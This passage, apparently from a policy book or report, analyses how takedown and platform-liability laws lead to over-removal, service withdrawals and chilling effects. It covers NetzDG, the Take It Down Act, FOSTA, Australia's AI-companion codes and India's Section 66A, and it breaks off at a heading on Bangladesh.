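Researchers can avoid having to judge whether real complaints are valid by sending false ones. In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay whose copyright had long expired. It then complained to each provider from a different address, pretending to own the copyright. Seven of the ten took the essay down.

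An Oxford team did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, using one British and one American provider. The British provider removed the passage without question. The American one asked the complainant to meet the formal requirements of the copyright act, including a statement under penalty of perjury. Two companies are only anecdotal evidence, but the result fits the view that paperwork filters out some bad complaints.

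Rishabh Dara's experiment in India is closer to the newer laws because it took place under 2011 rules that gave intermediaries 36 hours to act on complaints about many kinds of content. Dara sent seven companies deliberately flawed complaints that became increasingly unreasonable. Six removed more than the law required. Some acted on clearly invalid claims, and some deleted material he hadn't complained about.

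All of these tests are small, and the older two involved providers unlike today's platforms, which have thousands of moderators. The complaints were deliberately wrong, so the tests measure how often a company catches a bad complaint, not how common bad complaints are. Still, the companies had little to gain by defending a stranger's essay, as the formula assumes.

### Germany's law and the European Union's

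Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came into full effect in 2018. It required large social networks to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million. Critics expected mass deletion, and other governments soon copied the law.

In their first reports under Germany's Network Enforcement Act, covering the first half of 2018, Twitter said it had removed about 11% of the items that people reported under the law, Facebook about 21% and YouTube about 27%. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, concluded that the law had not made platforms delete reported items before reviewing them.

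The low rates make sense under the removal rule. Companies were fined when their system for handling complaints failed, and not normally for a single wrong decision. A company was therefore very unlikely to be punished for refusing any one complaint, however large the maximum fine. The best-known penalty, €2 million against Facebook in 2019, was for incomplete reporting of complaints. The seven-day limit also gave companies time to review the material.

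Removal rates are a poor measure of over-removal, however, because a company could delete 11% of reported posts and be wrong about most of them. Facebook and others also checked reported posts against their own rules before applying German law, and those rules ban a good deal of lawful speech. Marc Liesching, a media-law scholar in Leipzig, argued in 2021 that the over-removal happened at this step, since companies used their own rules to remove posts that the law would otherwise have required them to assess.

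The highest estimate comes from the Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns against speech restrictions. In 2024 it reported that 99.7% of the deleted comments it had collected from large German Facebook pages were lawful, as were 98.9% of those from German YouTube channels. But the figure for Sweden, which had not copied the German law, was about 95%, so most of the German deletions would probably have happened without the law. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter deleted a comment.

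Studies that found little over-removal looked at how platforms handled formal complaints, while those that found a lot looked at everything that disappeared. Neither group had a good comparison with what the platforms would have deleted without the law.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which replaced most of NetzDG in 2024, produces far more data because platforms must file a reason for each removal in a public database. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied the filings from November 2023 and found that platforms cited their own terms of service, rather than illegality, in more than 99% of cases. The entries do not include the removed material, so nobody outside the company can check whether a decision was right. Platforms have some room to refuse removal requests, because a complaint counts as knowledge of illegal content only if a careful provider could recognise the illegality without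 detailed legal analysis.

### The case for speed

Most research on over-removal is about platforms that face heavy liability for refusing removal requests. But for years, American platforms could refuse requests from victims of intimate-image abuse without liability. If *L* is zero, the formula gives a platform no legal reason to remove even an image it knows to be abusive.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan tested how X responds to different complaints by posting 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people. They reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed every image in the copyright group within 25 hours but had removed none of the others after three weeks. The images were of the same kind, and the main difference was that federal law backed only the copyright complaints.

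Victims' advocates want a short deadline because copies spread while a company deliberates, and nobody can take them back afterwards. Platforms have also made it hard to report images. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* describes reporting rules buried in terms of service and sites that require a victim to open an account, and sometimes prove her age, before she can report a picture of herself. Asking her for evidence adds to the delay, and people can seldom prove that they did not consent.

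Some critics of the Act accept much of this. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has studied victims of "nudify" apps and found that many fear the images will appear whenever an employer, college or date looks them up. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, she writes that prompt removal may relieve that fear. She also warns that victims have to report each image, and AI tools can make new ones faster than victims can report them.

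The advocates' argument for fast removal is strongest when the material is clearly intimate and clearly shows the person complaining, because wrongful removals are then rare and delay does lasting damage. Speed helps less when the dispute is over consent, because a quick decision is likely to be a guess.

### How the Take It Down Act works

The removal section of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and to sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It leaves out email, broadband providers and sites whose operators choose most of the content. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to provide a process for people to request the removal of intimate images of themselves.

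A request must be in writing and signed by the person in the image or someone authorised to act for them. It must identify the image, give enough information to find it, and include contact details. It must also include a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any information that would help the platform judge this.

The platform then has to remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". In its guidance for businesses, the FTC suggests hashing, which turns an image into a short code that software can match against later uploads, and sharing the codes with databases that other platforms use. Sharing the codes helps victims whose pictures are circulating on several sites, but a mistaken removal on one site could also block a lawful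 picture on others.

A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for the removal if the facts made unlawful publication "apparent", even if the image later turns out to be lawful. The law firm ZwillGen points out in *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) that this wording gives the most certainty in easy cases. A removal where unlawfulness was not apparent may fall outside the safe harbour. But American platforms already face little risk for deleting material, so the gap probably does not worry them much.

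The Act gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that there is no counter-notice, the procedure by which copyright law lets a user ask for material back. The removal section also has no penalty for false requests. Jess Miers, a law professor, writes in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) that a requester need not swear to anything and that the platform has to work out within 48 hours who the requester is. Miers expects most services to take requests at face value.

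The Act also requires platforms to remove some images whose publication it does not criminalize. To convict someone of publishing an adult's intimate image, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the image was not a matter of public concern, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that publishing it caused or was meant to cause harm. The removal section contains none of these limits.

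The removal duty may not cover deepfakes, which would make it narrower than its sponsors wanted. The Act's criminal section deals separately with intimate images and "digital forgeries", its term for deepfakes, while the removal section mentions only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes, although it also sets out good arguments for the opposite reading. The FTC treats deepfakes as covered, and few platforms are likely to challenge that interpretation.

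### Refusing a mistaken request

If a request has all four parts but is mistaken, the kind of mistake determines whether the platform breaks the law by refusing it.

A platform should not be liable for refusing to remove an image that is not intimate or that shows somebody other than the person asking. Its duty is to remove an "intimate visual depiction" at the request of a person who appears in it, and the Act takes its definition of that term from an earlier law that lists particular body parts and sexual acts. Miers gives an AI-generated video of President Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet as an example of satire that could disappear. Feet are not on the list, so the Act does not require platforms to remove the video. But Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself, and a nervous moderator might delete the video anyway.

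It is unclear whether a platform must remove an intimate image when the person shown in it requests removal but had agreed to its publication. The duty to remove begins when the platform receives a "valid" request, but the Act does not define "valid." ZwillGen describes two readings. Under the first, a request is valid once the paperwork is complete, so the platform must remove the image whether or not the requester had consented. Under the second, a request is valid only if the image was nonconsensual, so the platform can refuse and will be liable only if the image was in fact nonconsensual.

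Both readings have support. A requester need only state a good-faith belief, which suggests that a complete request is enough to require removal. But Congress made it a violation to fail to "reasonably comply", and the safe harbour depends on apparent unlawfulness, which implies that somebody has looked at the facts. The FTC also tells platforms to inform people that they have removed the content "or if not, why", so it evidently expects some refusals. A penalty for a careful, well-documented refusal is therefore unlikely, but no court has ruled on the question.

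The removal section covers a newsworthy intimate image if the person in it did not consent to its publication, because the section has no exception for matters of public concern. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published Miers's essay on his blog, gives the example of Anthony Weiner, a congressman who sent sexual pictures to women online and at first denied it. Goldman argues that under this law the women could not have shown the evidence. A platform that kept such a picture up would have to rely on the First Amendment or Section 230, and either defence would be untested.

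The removal rule depends heavily on how "valid" is read. If complete paperwork is enough, the penalty no longer depends on whether the material is unlawful. Using the earlier figures with *c* at $50, even a platform that is certain the image is lawful would gain $51 by keeping it but face an expected penalty of about $531. It would keep the image only if the chance of punishment were below about one in a thousand.

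Latham & Watkins, a large corporate law firm, advises platforms to err on the side of removing potentially unlawful deepfakes unless the content is clearly lawful. Pressable, a web-hosting company, does not go that far. Its *Take It Down Act Notice* says the company may need more context before it can decide, and includes a statement for submitters that is meant to reduce misuse.

### Enforcement so far

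The week before the duties began, the FTC's chairman sent letters to 15 large companies, including Meta, Apple, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. On May 19 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 unnamed companies that offer nudify tools. In the standard text of the letter, the FTC (2026) alleges that the recipient has no process for removal requests, and adds that this is not a formal finding. None of these actions concerned a platform that had considered a request and turned it down.

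The criminal section has applied since May 2025, and prosecutors have used it against individuals and websites. In April 2026 James Strahler, who had access to more than a hundred AI models and had harassed his victims by phone and online, pleaded guilty to publishing deepfakes. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which lobbied for the law, welcomed his conviction as the first of its kind, along with the government's seizure of two deepfake sites. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors in New York had also announced two arrests by mid-June. Judging by these accounts, all these cases are close to the law's intended target.

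The FTC appears not to have sued any platform under the Act by early December, and there appears to be no published count of complaints. Platforms therefore have no record from which to estimate *e*, the chance that a refusal leads to a penalty. They have to guess, and their lawyers have reason to choose a high estimate.

### Why nobody knows how many removals are wrong

There are no public figures on wrongful removals under the Act, mostly because of how Congress wrote it. Platforms do not have to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, and the Act has no counter-notice process that would create a record of users who objected. Copyright researchers could study millions of complaints because Google chose to give them to an archive, but requests about intimate images are rightly kept private, so a similar public collection is unlikely.

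If the FTC publishes complaint totals, they will not show how often platforms remove lawful images. The agency's website takes reports of platforms that failed to remove an image or had no process for requesting removal. A photographer or sex worker whose lawful picture was taken down has no equivalent place to report it.

Pfefferkorn has asked platforms to add figures to the transparency reports that many already issue once or twice a year, including how many removal requests they rejected as invalid and how many images they later restored. Reports for the first half of 2026 could have covered only six weeks of the new duty. Even a full year's figures could be incomplete, because a platform that deletes a picture under its own nudity rules may not count it as a removal under the Act.

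A count of reversals would also miss people who never learned why their picture was removed, or who did not complain. Test requests would be a better measure, and the removal section has no penalty that would stop researchers from repeating the Dutch experiment with lawful images of consenting adults. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

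## How services withdraw and people censor themselves

Test requests can show how often a platform deletes lawful pictures, but they miss two losses that leave no complaint or deleted file for researchers to count. A company may close a feature or leave a country because the legal risk is not worth it, and people may give up lawful activity before any company makes a decision about them.

### Why a company closes a feature

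Deleting one doubtful post costs a company very little. Keeping a feature open under a new law can bring large fixed costs, such as lawyers, moderators and an age-checking system. Let *n* be the number of users where the law applies, *g* what the company earns from each in a year, *r* the expected yearly cost per user of penalties and screening, and *K* the fixed yearly cost of complying. Staying makes financial sense only if:

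*n* × (*g* − *r*) > *K*

As a hypothetical example, if *K* is $200,000 and the company clears $4 per user after allowing for the risk, it needs more than 50,000 users there to make staying worthwhile. Small services tend to leave first because they are less likely to have enough users. In August 2025 Bluesky, a social network with a small staff, blocked everyone in Mississippi rather than build the age checks that a new state law required.

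If *r* is larger than *g*, no number of users is enough. This is always true of a free feature that earns nothing directly. The formula also understates the risk under a criminal law, because an owner cannot spread a prison sentence across customers.

### Backpage and the case for a new law

In 2010 the classified-ads site Craigslist was the leading American marketplace for paid sex. Seventeen state attorneys general pressed it to act, and that September it closed its "adult" section. According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, buyers and sellers then moved to the rival site Backpage.

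Adults who sold sex by choice used Backpage to find clients without working on the street, and traffickers used it to sell children. Three young women who sued the site alleged that they were repeatedly raped as teenagers. One said her pimp was enthusiastic about a feature that made it easy to get around the ban on sellers under eighteen. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2016 because Section 230 protected Backpage from liability for its users' ads.

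Senate investigators reported in 2017 that Backpage had been removing words such as "little girl" and "rape" from ads before publishing them. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff's view that this evidence would probably have weakened the site's immunity in later cases. But several years of failed lawsuits had persuaded Congress that victims needed an explicit exception to that immunity, and only two senators voted against FOSTA.

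Federal agents seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before President Trump signed the bill. Prosecutors had charged its owners and managers under older laws on money laundering and on using interstate facilities for prostitution. According to the trial judge's order in *USA v. Lacey*, a jury in 2023 convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey on one money-laundering count, acquitted him on another and could not agree on the rest. He received a five-year sentence, and Courthouse News reported that an appeals court let him stay free while he appealed.

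### What FOSTA added

The new crime of running an online service to promote or facilitate prostitution carries up to ten years in prison. The maximum rises to twenty-five if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

FOSTA also opened an exception in Section 230. Trafficking victims can sue a website if its conduct violates the federal trafficking law, and states can bring criminal charges if the conduct violates that law or amounts to the new crime. FOSTA also let state attorneys general sue traffickers on behalf of their residents. It defined "participation in a venture", a phrase in the existing trafficking statute, as knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating trafficking. The Justice Department had warned Congress that this definition might give prosecutors more to prove.

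Most of the confusion came from "facilitate", which the law does not define. In everyday English it means to make something easier. A website that tells sex workers which payment companies will accept them, or warns them about a violent client, makes their work easier. In criminal law the word often means the same as aiding and abetting, which requires intent to help someone commit a crime. A federal appeals court in Washington said in 2020 that both readings were possible.

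### Which closures the law caused

Craigslist closed its personal ads, including the sections that had nothing to do with sex, two days after the Senate passed the bill. "Any tool or service can be misused," the company wrote, adding that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts in the same week. Pounced.org, a small dating site for fans of animal characters, closed too and blamed the law.

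The GAO correctly concluded that it could not separate FOSTA's effect on the online sex market as a whole from that of the Backpage seizure. Individual closures are easier to explain. Craigslist closed its personals section two weeks before the seizure, citing the law. The evidence is weaker for later changes. Commentators often blame FOSTA for Tumblr's ban on adult content in December 2018, but Apple had removed Tumblr from its app store the month before, after child abuse images got past the site's filters.

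Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, advertised on Craigslist until it closed its "therapeutic services" section. He says he lost a substantial number of clients, though nobody used the law against him. Because his business was lawful and Congress had no objection to it, this is as clear a case of off-target application as any in the record.

Other people limited their own activities. Koszyk joined four other plaintiffs in a constitutional challenge to FOSTA, and *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (Millett, 2023) sets out what each said about the law's effects. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sex workers' safety, withheld some of its publications. Alex Andrews, who runs a website where sex workers share warnings, sat on the board of a group that cancelled a tool for reporting violence. Plaintiffs have a reason to describe such harms, because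 a court will only hear a challenge from someone the law has affected. But a cancelled project is better evidence than a statement that somebody felt afraid, because cancelling is a definite act.

### What happened to sex workers

Most of the evidence on safety comes from surveys by sex workers' own organisations. *What Happened the Last Time Congress Amended § 230* (Jurecic, 2022) summarises two of them. In an online survey by COYOTE-RI, a Rhode Island group, 60% of respondents said FOSTA had led them to take less safe clients. The share who could screen clients fell from 92% before the law to 63% after it. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, 72.5% reported more economic instability since April 2018 and a third reported more violence.

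Hacking//Hustling surveyed 98 people online, and a partner group questioned another 38 who worked on the street in Massachusetts. The online respondents were people an advocacy group could reach who chose to answer, and they were recalling conditions from two years earlier. Even a random sample of 98 would give the 72.5% figure a margin of error of about nine points either way. The surveys probably missed people who had left the trade and people under a trafficker's control. They also had no comparison group, so they cannot separate FOSTA's effects from those of Backpage's closure any better than the GAO could. COYOTE-RI asked about Backpage directly, and 45% of its respondents said they could no longer support themselves after it closed.

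Police figures also suggest a move to street work, but they are no easier to interpret. San Antonio recorded 58% more prostitution arrests between March and August 2018 than in the same months of 2017, and Phoenix and Sacramento also reported increases. These increases could reflect more people working on the street or more police looking for them. Women in New Zealand, where sex work is legal, told reporters that losing Backpage had pushed them onto the street. The American seizure of the site in a criminal case explains that loss better than FOSTA does.

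The surveys are therefore good evidence that many sex workers were worse off after April 2018, but weak evidence of how many or by how much. The harm is plausible because people who lose a way to check clients in advance must either accept more risk or turn down work. But a forecaster who treats these percentages as the measured effect of one statute would overstate what the surveys show.

### How little prosecutors used the new crime

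By March 2021 the GAO had found one case under the aggravated version of the offence. In an earlier case, the judge acquitted the defendant of the basic version without sending that count to the jury. From 2014 to 2020, federal prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled sex-ad sites, nearly all under racketeering and money-laundering laws. Officials told the GAO that those laws worked and that the new one was untested.

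The one aggravated case was against Wilhan Martono, who ran CityXGuide, a successor to Backpage. He pleaded guilty in 2021, and the U.S. Attorney's Office (2022) announced a sentence of more than eight years and the forfeiture of over $15 million. The count he admitted, "promotion of prostitution and reckless disregard of sex trafficking", takes its name from the statute, but an operator can commit the offence without any trafficking. Prosecutors described his site as a leading source of ads for trafficking victims, and Justice Department officials told the GAO that they pursue prostitution sites when there are also signs of trafficking. By these accounts, prosecutors used FOSTA much as its sponsors had said they would, but Koszyk still lost his advertising because of the law.

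The GAO also found that after April 2018 many sites moved their servers and domain names abroad, mostly to Europe, while sellers spread across social media, dating apps and review boards. A 2019 FBI document described a significant drop in the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers. The document attributes the drop to the loss of Backpage, which had generally answered legal requests for information, though critics often count the drop against FOSTA.

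### Lawsuits by victims

Victims who sue rely mainly on an older provision that lets them recover money from anyone who knowingly benefits from a venture that the person "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. FOSTA's exception to Section 230 is narrower because it requires the website's own conduct to violate the criminal trafficking law. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), parents and victims argued that Reddit had profited from forums where users posted sexual images of children. The Ninth Circuit held that a site must have actually known of the trafficking and assisted it, so failing to stop it was not enough. By the time of Judge Millett's opinion, every court to decide the question had agreed that the exception requires actual knowledge.

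A software supplier can be liable for trafficking it should have known about, while the website that ran the ads is liable only for trafficking it knew about, because Section 230 may not protect the supplier. Salesforce sold Backpage software for managing customer relationships, and victims allege that it advised the site on how to grow. One of them, known in court as G.G., ran away from home at thirteen, and a trafficker advertised her on Backpage. The Seventh Circuit revived her suit in 2023 by two votes to one. It reasoned that Section 230 did not apply because she was suing Salesforce for helping Backpage's business, not for publishing anyone's words. The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in other victims' suits in 2024.

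Neither appeals court decided whether Salesforce had done anything wrong. The company is very different from the websites that FOSTA's sponsors talked about, but the older provision covers benefiting from trafficking and isn't limited to websites. If the allegations are true, Salesforce knowingly helped Backpage expand and is a reasonable defendant. The concern is that suppliers who know much less, such as a web host or a payroll service, may drop any customer connected with sex.

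### The court's narrower reading

The constitutional challenge failed in July 2023, but the plaintiffs won much of what they wanted. Judge Millett wrote for the court that "facilitate" means aiding and abetting, because it appears beside "promote" in a criminal statute. Under that reading, the law does not cover general advocacy, safety advice to sex workers or the preservation of old web pages. The Justice Department had argued for this reading, so it is unlikely to prosecute under the wider one. The EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers helped bring the case, called the narrowing a significant improvement but said it left online intermediaries with unanswered questions.

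The ruling came more than five years after the closures, and Craigslist's personal ads appear never to have returned. A company that has already lost a feature's users gains little by reopening it, and one appeals court's ruling does not bind judges in the rest of the country. Even the narrower reading covers a site operator who intends to find customers for a consenting adult's prostitution, because the court counted soliciting customers as promoting prostitution.

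### Two readings of the same record

Critics of FOSTA think it failed and did a lot of harm. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) describes how they seized on the GAO's report as confirmation. Eric Goldman wrote in a blog post, *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality By Narrowing It* (2023), that even in its narrowed form the law was "a discredit to its supporters".

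Supporters of FOSTA point first to the Martono case. Senator Rob Portman, a sponsor of the law, praised the guilty plea in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman Encourages Survivors of CityXGuide Advertisements to Come Forward*. Some anti-trafficking groups think FOSTA was too narrow and that the courts then weakened it. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation represented two boys who sued Twitter over sexual videos of them that it had been slow to remove. Their trafficking claim failed after the *Reddit* ruling. From the boys' perspective, requiring proof of what a company actually knew rewards companies that avoid finding out.

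Supporters could also argue that there were few prosecutions because the law deterred wrongdoers. The GAO's report contains no data showing that trafficking ads declined, and its account of a market scattering across more sites suggests that the ads moved elsewhere. But GAO official Gretta Goodwin told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that calling the law useless after three years "may be premature".

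The two sides disagree more about the baseline than about the facts. Critics compare 2019 with a market in which Backpage still operated, and supporters compare it with one in which Backpage had immunity and victims had no remedy. Backpage was already under indictment when FOSTA became law, so neither comparison isolates the law's effect.

### Measuring what people did not say

Researchers have tried to measure chilling effects more directly. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney used Wikipedia traffic from before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about American mass surveillance. He collected monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. His method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend to the months before an event, extends it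 past the event and compares it with what happened.

Views of material about terrorism dropped by roughly 20% after the news broke in June 2013. They had been rising before then, and afterwards they began to fall. Reading about terrorism is lawful, and the most obvious explanation is that some people feared the government would notice.

The study measured what people did when they didn't know a researcher would be counting, but it cannot show why they did it. Interest in terrorism may have been fading by the summer of 2013, because the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April, two months before the Snowden stories. Penney compared the articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which helps rule out a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic but is less useful for ruling out a change in the news about terrorism. The 20% figure is also weak evidence of how people react to a new statute,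 because the event was a revelation about surveillance.

Penney's survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would respond to hypothetical events, including government monitoring, a law against certain kinds of online speech, and a legal notice sent to them personally. Many said they would speak less or more carefully, and younger people and women tended to report stronger effects. A survey can compare responses to different kinds of legal threat, which is seldom possible with traffic data. But people may not act as they say they would, and describing a threat in a question can encourage them to say it would worry them.

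The First Amendment scholar Leslie Kendrick makes the sceptical case in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013), arguing that courts have built doctrine on guesses about how much speech a law deters and how much of it requiring proof of intent will bring back. The Supreme Court was also sceptical in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), where it refused to hear a challenge to Army surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs' feeling of being deterred was not a concrete enough injury.

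A law can also encourage speech. In *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019), Danielle Citron and Penney report survey evidence that a law against online harassment would make some people, especially women, more willing to take part online. A forecast that counts the people a law silences, but not those silenced by harassers who might speak because of it, will overstate the net loss of speech.

The sceptics are right that the size of most chilling effects is unknown, but the effects may not be small. When one state passes a law and its neighbour does not, researchers could get better estimates by comparing lawful posts or refused requests in both states before and after. For AI services, this would require companies to release figures by state, as xAI did in a limited way when it defended its changes to Grok in Minnesota.

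### Early withdrawals by AI services

Australia has the clearest early record of AI services withdrawing. Since March 9, 2026, industry codes there have required internet services, including chatbots, to keep pornography, extreme violence and material on self-harm and eating disorders away from under-18s. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million. A week before the deadline, Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reported that nine of the 50 most popular text-based AI products had introduced or announced age checks. Eleven either filtered the restricted content for everyone or planned to block Australians, and thirty had taken no visible steps.

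Filtering content for all users satisfies the code but also denies adults material they may lawfully see. The review grouped filters and country blocks together, so it does not show how many services were leaving. HammerAI, a companion-chatbot provider, said it would block Australia at first. Far more services ignored the law than overreacted to it, at least before the regulator had taken anyone to court.

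The regulator, eSafety, had already questioned four companion services in October 2025. Its transparency report found that none had meaningful age checks. Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff and did not check all its models for prompts about child sexual abuse. Chub AI then blocked Australia, as would be expected from the fixed-cost formula for a company starting with almost no safety measures. Chai replaced free chat with a subscription. Character.AI removed chat for under-18s, but it had been facing wrongful-death suits over young users in the United States, so the Australian inquiry was at most one reason.

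eSafety regards these changes as progress, and for children they probably are. It estimates that about 200,000 Australian children have used an AI companion. Adults who used Chub AI lawfully lost it as well, and there appears to be no count of how many there were or whether they moved to a service with weaker safeguards, as Backpage's customers did.

Some withdrawals remove the services the regulator targeted. eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reports that three linked services blocked Australian users in mid-2026, after the regulator ordered one of them, with 50,000 Australian visits a month, to add age checks within 14 days. The services say they will stay offline until the checks are in place. Three others that left in late 2025 have since returned under new owners, with age checks, so a count taken soon after enforcement would overstate how many services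 had left permanently.

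## How officials choose targets and extend powers

Australians could use dozens of AI companion services in October 2025, and the regulator eSafety questioned four of them. Nearly every enforcer makes choices like this, because laws forbid far more than officials have the staff to pursue. The FTC, for example, enforces competition and consumer protection law across most of the American economy with fewer than 1,500 employees. Forecasting how a new law will work therefore requires guessing whom officials will pick, and why.

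### What officials gain from a case

An official with a small budget has reason to prefer cases that are easy to prove. Online speech cases are among the easiest, since the post usually carries a name and a date, and a screenshot may be most of the evidence. Investigating an anonymous deepfake seller abroad could take months and never lead to an arrest.

Publicity matters too, particularly to elected officials, who gain more from opposing a famous company than an obscure one. Missouri's attorney general Josh Hawley opened an investigation of Google in 2017 and won a US Senate seat a year later. His successor, Eric Schmitt, sued the federal government over its contacts with social media companies and won the state's other seat in 2022. Democrats have done the same. Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, led the states' campaign against Craigslist's adult section, which closed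 two months before he won his Senate race. He had been pressing the company since 2008, and there is no need to doubt his sincerity.

Most companies settle, so judges never test many of the legal theories behind these cases. An FTC consent order requires a commissioners' vote and a public comment period, but not a judge's approval. In September 2024 the agency, then under a Democratic majority, accused a small company called Rytr of supplying the means to deceive, because its AI writing assistant could generate product reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Two Republican commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. That December the agency set the order aside, saying the original complaint had not described a violation. By then Rytr had gone a year without the feature, and no court had ruled on the agency's theory.

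### Why criminal laws keep growing

William Stuntz's *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) offers the best-known explanation of why legislators write the broad laws that give officials these choices. Voters reward legislators for opposing a harm. Legislators risk little by writing a broad offence, since they don't have to pay for each prosecution and prosecutors take the blame for bad ones. Prosecutors welcome offences with fewer things to prove, because easy proof produces guilty pleas. Judges might object, but their job is to interpret the statutes that legislators write. None of these groups gains much from a narrower law. Stuntz concluded that prosecutors are "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers".

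The lopsided votes for Minnesota's nudification ban and for FOSTA fit this account.

Other scholars dispute parts of Stuntz's argument. Huigens (2002), in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law*, agreed that a wide choice of offences gives prosecutors something like legislative power, but thought Stuntz had "misdiagnosed the problem". *Tales of Democracy's Dysfunction are Greatly Exaggerated* argues that the premise that criminal law only ever expands fails to account for much of American practice. Legislatures do sometimes narrow criminal law, as when Maryland softened its treatment of teenage sexting two years after S.K. lost, and when Congress cut back RICO.

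Stuntz's account also depends on defendants having no lobby. This is true of a man who shares an intimate picture of his former girlfriend, but not of OpenAI or Google, which can afford to fight over every clause. The account should therefore predict the breadth of image and election-deepfake offences better than that of frontier-developer laws.

### When a priority becomes targeting

An agency can reasonably start with the largest services or those that draw the most complaints, because these priorities can be stated without mentioning anyone's opinions. An official targets by viewpoint when they would have left the same conduct alone if the speaker had taken the other side.

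Courts find it hard to separate prosecutions of people who are easy to find from prosecutions meant to punish their views. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted a handful of the hundreds of thousands of men who failed to register for the military draft. Nearly all the men it chose had written to officials to announce their refusal. The Supreme Court upheld the policy, reasoning that the government had picked men who were easy to find. It required a defendant to show that the government chose him because of his protest, not merely that it knew protesters would suffer most. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court added that defendants who want to see the government's files on its charging choices must first offer evidence that it did not prosecute similar people, though the best evidence of that is often in those files.

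Few defendants overcome these obstacles, so the small number of rulings that find selective enforcement is weak evidence of how often it happens. Counts of who files cases, and against whom, are better evidence where they exist.

### India's Section 66A

India's parliament added Section 66A to the Information Technology Act through a bill that both houses passed within two days in December 2008. The section made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send "grossly offensive" messages online, or false ones meant to cause "annoyance" or "inconvenience". The government's stated reasons for the bill included phishing, identity theft and video voyeurism. In November 2012 police near Mumbai arrested a young woman who had complained on Facebook that the city had shut down for a politician's funeral, and a friend who had liked the post.

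In January 2013, the central government responded by advising police not to make arrests without a senior officer's approval (Anand 2021, *What we learned while developing the Zombie Tracker*). The advisory doesn't seem to have changed much. Human Rights Watch (2016) cites official figures of 4,192 cases and 2,423 arrests for 2014.

India's Supreme Court struck down Section 66A in March 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, because its wording was too vague for even trained judges to apply consistently. The government had promised to enforce the law reasonably, but the judges replied that the law would outlast any one government.

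The 2015 police figures for Section 66A list 4,154 cases and 3,137 arrests, and India TV noted that arrests had risen in the year the law was struck down. But an official of the crime records bureau told Human Rights Watch that the figures also include Section 66, which covers ordinary computer offences, and that a printing mistake had hidden this. The totals therefore overstate the use of Section 66A by an unknown amount. Some of the cases also came before the March ruling.

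Later evidence is firmer. The Supreme Court Observer's *Implementing Shreya Singhal #1* reports more than 1,300 cases filed after the judgment, citing the same bureau. The Hindu reported that a civil liberties group told the court 745 cases were still pending in 11 states. According to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Dead and Alive*, the states and High Courts admitted to 470 in their affidavits, which is the safest figure because it comes from the authorities. The practice continued after a 2019 order to send copies of the judgment to officials across the country. In October 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *Peoples Union for Civil Liberties versus Union of India & Ors* (2022), told police chiefs to instruct every officer not to register such complaints, and deleted the section from all pending cases.

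Much of this was probably due to bad communication. Sekhri and Gupta (2018), in *Section 66A and other legal zombies*, blamed "signal failure" between institutions, and the records official similarly described judgments that never reach the police station. The Quint, reporting on their paper, attributed it to a mix of ignorance and defiance. The crime figures and court counts show how widely police will use a vague offence and how long they can keep using it after its repeal, but they can't show partisan targeting because they don't record whom the accused had criticised.

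Police can also turn to related offences. In April 2025, officers in Kolkata registered a case over Facebook posts that a man found defamatory, and included two sections on damage to computers. Sixteen months later, in *Dipankar Guha vs The State Of West Bengal & Anr*, Justice Kausik Chanda (2026) agreed that posting on Facebook did not amount to damaging a computer.

### Bangladesh's Digital Security Act

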